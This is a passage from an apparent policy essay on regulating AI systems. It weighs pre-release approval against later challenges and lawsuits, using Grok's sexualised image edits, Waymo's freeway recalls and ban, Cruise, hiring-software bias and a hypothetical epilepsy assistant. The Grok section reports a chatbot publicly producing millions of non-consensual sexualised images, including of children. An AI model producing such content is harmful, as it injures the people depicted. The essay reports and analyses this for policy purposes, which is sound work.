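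OpenAI and Waymo made the two fastest corrections themselves. They could see what their systems were doing and didn't need anyone's permission to change them. In the invented example, a 30-day review would waste money if corrections were this fast. But a company will act this quickly only if it notices the fault and wants to fix it, and lawmakers cannot safely assume either.

### A fast harm: Grok's sexualised images

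Harm can spread quickly through a product that already has a large audience. In late 2025, users of the social network X could give a short instruction to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it would edit photographs of real people. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the chatbot with requests, many of them to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

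*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The number jumped after Musk's post and fell once X restricted the feature, so it did not follow the curve in the formula. With steady growth, it would have had to double every 2.4 days to rise that much.

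Estimates of how many images were sexualised vary because researchers counted different things. For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, which implies just over three million. Its count included men and children, and its definition of sexualised covered people in swimwear.

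The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from that a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put that estimate off by about a fifth in either direction.

Two other analyses support the general picture. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). None of these figures shows the number of victims, since users may have altered photographs of the same person many times.

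India acted first, when its technology ministry sent X a notice on 2 January (News On AIR, *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X*, 2026) and gave the company 72 hours to comply (OECD, *Indian Government Orders X to Address AI-Generated Obscene Content on Grok*, 2026). Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the same weekend, making them the first countries to do so (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026). The EU opened its formal investigation on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In the United States, Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized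 Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described government intervention as limited on 19 January.

X first restricted the feature on 8 January by limiting image generation to paying users. The following week, it said that Grok's account on X would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. It is unclear how much India's notice or Ofcom's deadline influenced X, because the company also faced angry users and bad publicity. Even the first restriction came too late for the people who appeared in the 4.4 million images without their consent.

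The formal cases have taken much longer. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this matter, and announced that its staff would test Grok on X using their own accounts. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows it had still not issued a provisional decision, which must come before any fine. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented. The EU's case was also undecided on 3 December.

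A short review would probably have caught the fault, because an examiner only had to upload a photograph and ask Grok to remove the clothes. UK law requires platforms to update their risk assessment before a significant change, and Ofcom is investigating whether X did so. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Under both UK and EU rules, the platform does its own assessment and needs no one's consent to switch on a feature. A binding check lasting a few days would have been a small burden on X compared with the harm, although reviewers might have missed a less obvious fault.

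### A slow harm: biased hiring software

A biased hiring program is likely to do its damage much more gradually. Suppose one wrongly turns away 20 older applicants a day, and each loses $5,000 in earnings on average. The harm starts at $0.1 million a day, as in the earlier example, but it grows only as more employers buy the program. If the harm stayed constant, a $150 million review with a 5% chance of preventing it would take 30,000 days, or about 82 years, to pay for itself.

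Checking a hiring program can cost far less than $150 million, however. If comparing the scores of older and younger applicants delays sales by three days at $50,000 a day, it costs $150,000. With the same chances of a defect and of catching it, the comparison would save $1.5 million over 300 days, ten times its cost. Slow harm is therefore a good reason to skip an expensive review, but not a cheap test.

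The response time may also be far longer than 300 days, because rejected applicants don't know why they were rejected. Over five years, the expected saving from the test would rise to about $9 million. Correcting the program later would be a better option if employers had to keep the scores and check them regularly. They could then find the people the program had wrongly rejected and compensate them for lost wages. A comparable remedy is rarely possible once strangers have copied a sexualised image.

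Whether these response times are short enough depends on the harm as well as on how long a model stays in service. GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and remained ChatGPT's standard model until August 2025, about 15 months. Ofcom might have finished a case in that time and still been too late for nearly everyone in Grok's images, because most of the public damage happened in two weeks. An employer may keep the same hiring program for years, so even a decision that took 28 months could protect many future applicants, provided that it also applied to the program's later versions.

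## Using approval and challenge together

A short test before release would probably have shown that Grok would edit photographs to undress people, but some faults appear only after heavy use. Governments therefore combine safety rules with lawsuits for many dangerous products, including medicines and toxic waste. Economists mostly treated the two as alternatives and recommended whichever cost less to run. Shavell argued for combining them because companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that a safety rule can help even if every victim sues and every company can pay.

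### Why a modest rule can improve on lawsuits

Under negligence law, a company pays for an accident only if a court decides that it took too little care. The company has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will demand.

In an invented example, a developer can spend up to $20 million on safety testing. If it spends *x* million, the expected harm is (20 − *x*)² ÷ 20 million. Harm is therefore $20 million with no testing, $5 million if *x* is 10, and zero if *x* is 20. The combined cost of testing and harm is lowest at *x* = 10. The developer thinks a court could demand any amount of testing from nothing to $20 million, all equally likely. On average it expects the court to demand the ideal amount, but it still spends too little:

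1. If the developer has already spent $10 million, another $1 million would prevent about $1 million of harm.
2. The developer has a 50% chance of having to pay for that harm, so preventing it is worth only $0.5 million to the developer.
3. The extra testing also lowers its chance of losing in court by five percentage points. With $5 million at stake, this is worth $0.25 million.
4. The developer would therefore gain $0.75 million by spending $1 million, so it stops earlier, at about $8.5 million.

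Now suppose a regulator requires at least $5 million of testing, and courts never accept less. A court could then demand anything from $5 million to $20 million. A developer that has spent $10 million has a two-thirds chance of losing, so preventing another $1 million of harm is worth $0.67 million to it. The lower chance of losing is worth another $0.33 million. Another $1 million of testing would just pay for itself, so the developer spends the ideal $10 million, twice what the rule requires.

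If the rule required $10 million, the developer would spend about $11.8 million on testing to improve its chances in court. Testing and harm would cost $15.2 million in total, compared with $15.1 million with no rule and $15 million with the $5 million rule. The differences are small in this example, but they show why a rule that works alongside lawsuits should require less than the ideal amount of testing.

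The rule helps only if companies would otherwise take too little care. If they know fairly well what courts require, they tend to take slightly too much care to be safe, and the rule makes this worse. The working-paper version, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), contrasts car accidents, where courts have long experience, with genetic engineering, which was then new. Advanced AI is closer to genetic engineering, because courts have barely begun to decide how much testing a developer owes the public.

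Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in the proof. The proof relies on the harm a company pays for when it loses in court being equal to the average harm, but courts may be strictest when the harm is greatest. The result holds if damages equal the harm expected beforehand and the chance of an accident does not depend on how strict the court turns out to be. The model also depends on perfect enforcement of the safety rule, which is a more practical difficulty.

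*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to use both: money cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's problems on freeways are an example of a permit and a recall being used to address the same fault. Waymo needs no federal permit, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve where and how its driverless cars operate. The DMV approved a wider range of operating conditions on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. In that letter, Waymo asked a second state agency to approve its updated passenger safety plan.

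In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall the cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

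The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways under both its deployment and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). The ban became public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in the other states too.

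Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for cars responding badly to police officers directing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that cars had entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without any collisions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished the software update for the second fault on 6 November, before filing the recall.

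Press reports give conflicting numbers of recalled cars. The figure of 3,871 comes from the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The November recalls cover 4,488 cars, according to Rivers, because they include the sixth generation. The Machine Record, a website that tracks such incidents, lists a report that gives 3,871 for November, probably because it confuses the two recalls. The flooding recall in May covered a similar number, 3,791.

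At the end of November, Waymo still had no final repair for the closed-lane fault, and its driverless cars were staying off freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo could test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The DMV had given no date for lifting the ban.

### What the permit added

The permit put the burden of proof on Waymo. After the June recall, Waymo chose the repair itself and decided when its cars were ready to return. Now it has to convince the DMV that its cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California's freeways. The DMV imposed the ban six days after the Route 101 incident and didn't have to identify the software fault first. NHTSA would have needed a formal finding before it could order a recall.

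The permit did not stop the fault from returning. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions already imposed in response to the May incidents. The order also applies only in California. Waymo had paused freeway driving on its own earlier in the year, so it might have done the same in November without an order. But in California it can no longer end the pause when it chooses.

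The DMV took stronger action against Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It accused the company of not showing officials the part of the video in which the car dragged her, but Cruise disputed the accusation. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later, and on 7 November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

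The permit decision came 14 days before the recall in Cruise's case and eight days before it in Waymo's. A permit also lets officials act against a company they think has misled them, even before they understand the technical fault. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Losing its permits probably hurt it far more than the payment did. It never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it that December. Waymo lost only its freeway driving, so it can keep operating while it works on a repair.

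### Four combinations

An authority could give an AI system provisional approval for a year and let outsiders file oppositions during most of that time. The approval would then lapse unless the developer supplied good evidence from actual use. However, provisional approvals can be hard to end. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker confirm the benefit. A trial published in 2019 did not find a benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023. Outsiders may also file few oppositions, as with patents in digital technology.

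A developer could instead release a system in stages, so that a fault reaches fewer people before somebody finds it. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its operating areas. Stages work best for harm that would otherwise spread quickly, but they work badly when the fault is rare. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a first stage of 10,000. Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, if the first patients to use a system have a nurse's help, they may ask clearer questions than later patients who use it at home.

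In a third scheme, the authority would approve a system quickly based on the developer's signed statements, and the law would punish false statements. Rewards for insiders could help expose lies. But an honest mistake would go unpunished, and a penalty might come years after the harm. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients could not use state law to sue a consultant for allegedly lying to the FDA, because policing such fraud was the agency's job. A law on AI would therefore need to state who besides the authority may sue.

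Finally, a petition with enough evidence of danger could shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show that the disputed use was safe or stop offering it. The threshold for this evidence would be hard to set. If petitioners needed only five dangerous answers to questions of their choice, an automated search could probably find them for nearly every chatbot. Patients and doctors, however, could never meet a threshold that required internal records. A fairer threshold would be a rate of dangerous answers to typical questions, which the authority's staff could check.

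### An invented assistant

Suppose a law combines all four devices, and a company builds an AI assistant that advises people on their epilepsy drugs. The law sets a limit of one dangerous answer in 1,000 conversations and requires the company to disclose every test result above that limit, including results for particular groups of patients.

| Day | Step | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer applies with signed test results | No deadline |
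| 30 | The authority approves the assistant for one year and 10,000 users | No release, but the developer can ask a court to order a decision |
| 120 | The authority raises the limit to 500,000 users | The limit stays at 10,000 |
| 203 | Neurologists file a petition | No deadline |
| 210 | The authority's staff repeat the neurologists' tests | The developer must answer as if staff had confirmed the results |
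| 240 | The developer proves its repair | Approval ends for the disputed use |
| 300 | The nine-month opposition period ends | Outsiders must use petitions instead |
| 395 | The authority decides whether to renew the approval | The approval lapses |

Before approving the assistant, the authority runs 3,000 typical conversations and finds no dangerous answers. But the assistant gives dangerous advice in 11 of every 1,000 conversations with patients who take two epilepsy drugs. These patients account for 5% of conversations, so only about 150 of the 3,000 involved one. If the assistant is safe for everyone else, there was a 19% chance that the test would find nothing wrong.

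The neurologists run 1,000 conversations about patients on two drugs and get 12 dangerous answers, which is above the threshold of five for shifting the burden. The authority's staff get a similar result, so on day 210 the authority suspends the assistant's advice for these patients and leaves the rest available. The developer has 30 days to fix the fault and complete 3,000 new conversations about patients on two drugs without a dangerous answer. If it succeeds, the assistant can advise these patients again, starting with a small group.

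If each user has four conversations every 90 days, the assistant will have given about 1,100 dangerous answers by day 210. If the developer had released it to ten million people on day 30, it would have given about 44,000, unless having more users had exposed the fault sooner.

In November of that year, an engineer reveals that the developer knew about the fault before applying for approval and left the result out of its application. The engineer can then sue for a share of the penalty for the false statement. Without the neurologists or the engineer, the fault might have lasted at least until the renewal on day 395.

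The scheme would need enough staff to meet its deadlines, and NHTSA's record shows that this can't safely be assumed. The defaults in the last column of the table therefore matter as much as the dates. Each default also gives somebody a reason to cause delay. For instance, rivals could flood the authority with petitions, hoping that staff would miss the seven-day limit and the developer would have to answer them all.

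### When approval blocks lawsuits

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it above the pressure limit on its label. Riegel needed emergency surgery and later sued the maker, Medtronic. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, and federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the law blocked claims demanding a safer design or label than the FDA had approved. Patients can still sue under state law if the maker broke the FDA's requirements.

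A device maker's protection from injury lawsuits depends on how thoroughly the FDA reviewed the device. The Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for full approval, compared with 20 hours on a 510(k) clearance. The Court had held in 1996 that 510(k) clearance does not normally block these lawsuits. Nearly all AI-enabled devices reached the market through 510(k), so most of their makers can still be sued.

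There is a reasonable argument for protecting approved products from lawsuits. A jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, so it may demand a change that would do more harm than good. Juries in different states may also make conflicting demands. A company has more reason to accept a strict review if passing it brings some protection, which could help persuade developers of general-purpose models to volunteer for one.

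Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented in Riegel's case, did not believe that Congress meant a law protecting patients from dangerous devices to take away their right to compensation. Lawsuits can also uncover facts that a regulator never saw. If approval blocks lawsuits, a company has less reason to do more than the rule requires. In the earlier example, a developer protected from lawsuits would spend only the required $5 million on testing. Testing and harm would then cost about $16.3 million in total, which is worse than having lawsuits and no rule. The regulator would have to require the full $10 million and know that this was the right amount.

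A compromise would protect a developer only for the uses and risks that the authority examined, and would end that protection if the developer concealed test results or failed to report incidents. The epilepsy assistant's developer would then have no protection for advice to patients taking two drugs, because it had hidden the risks of that advice. Broader protection would be hard to justify for a general-purpose model, since no authority could examine more than a small part of its uses.

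### When challenges change the first check

Officials who expect outsiders to catch their mistakes may check less carefully, which can be sensible. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the US patent office was right not to examine every patent in depth, because few patents matter and courts can look closely at those that do. The argument is weaker for AI, where a mistake may injure people before anyone files a challenge. It also holds only if outsiders can still bring challenges. When the US patent office began refusing most petitions for review in 2025, the patents it had granted after a brief examination remained in force.

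Challenges can also make officials too cautious. If outsiders can contest an approval but the developer cannot contest a refusal, an official who wants to avoid an embarrassing reversal is safer refusing. American rules on standing tend to create the opposite problem, because they favour developers. An authority could reduce both problems by letting the two sides appeal on the same terms. It could also review a random sample of its decisions again, more fully, to learn how often its first check was wrong even when nobody filed a challenge.
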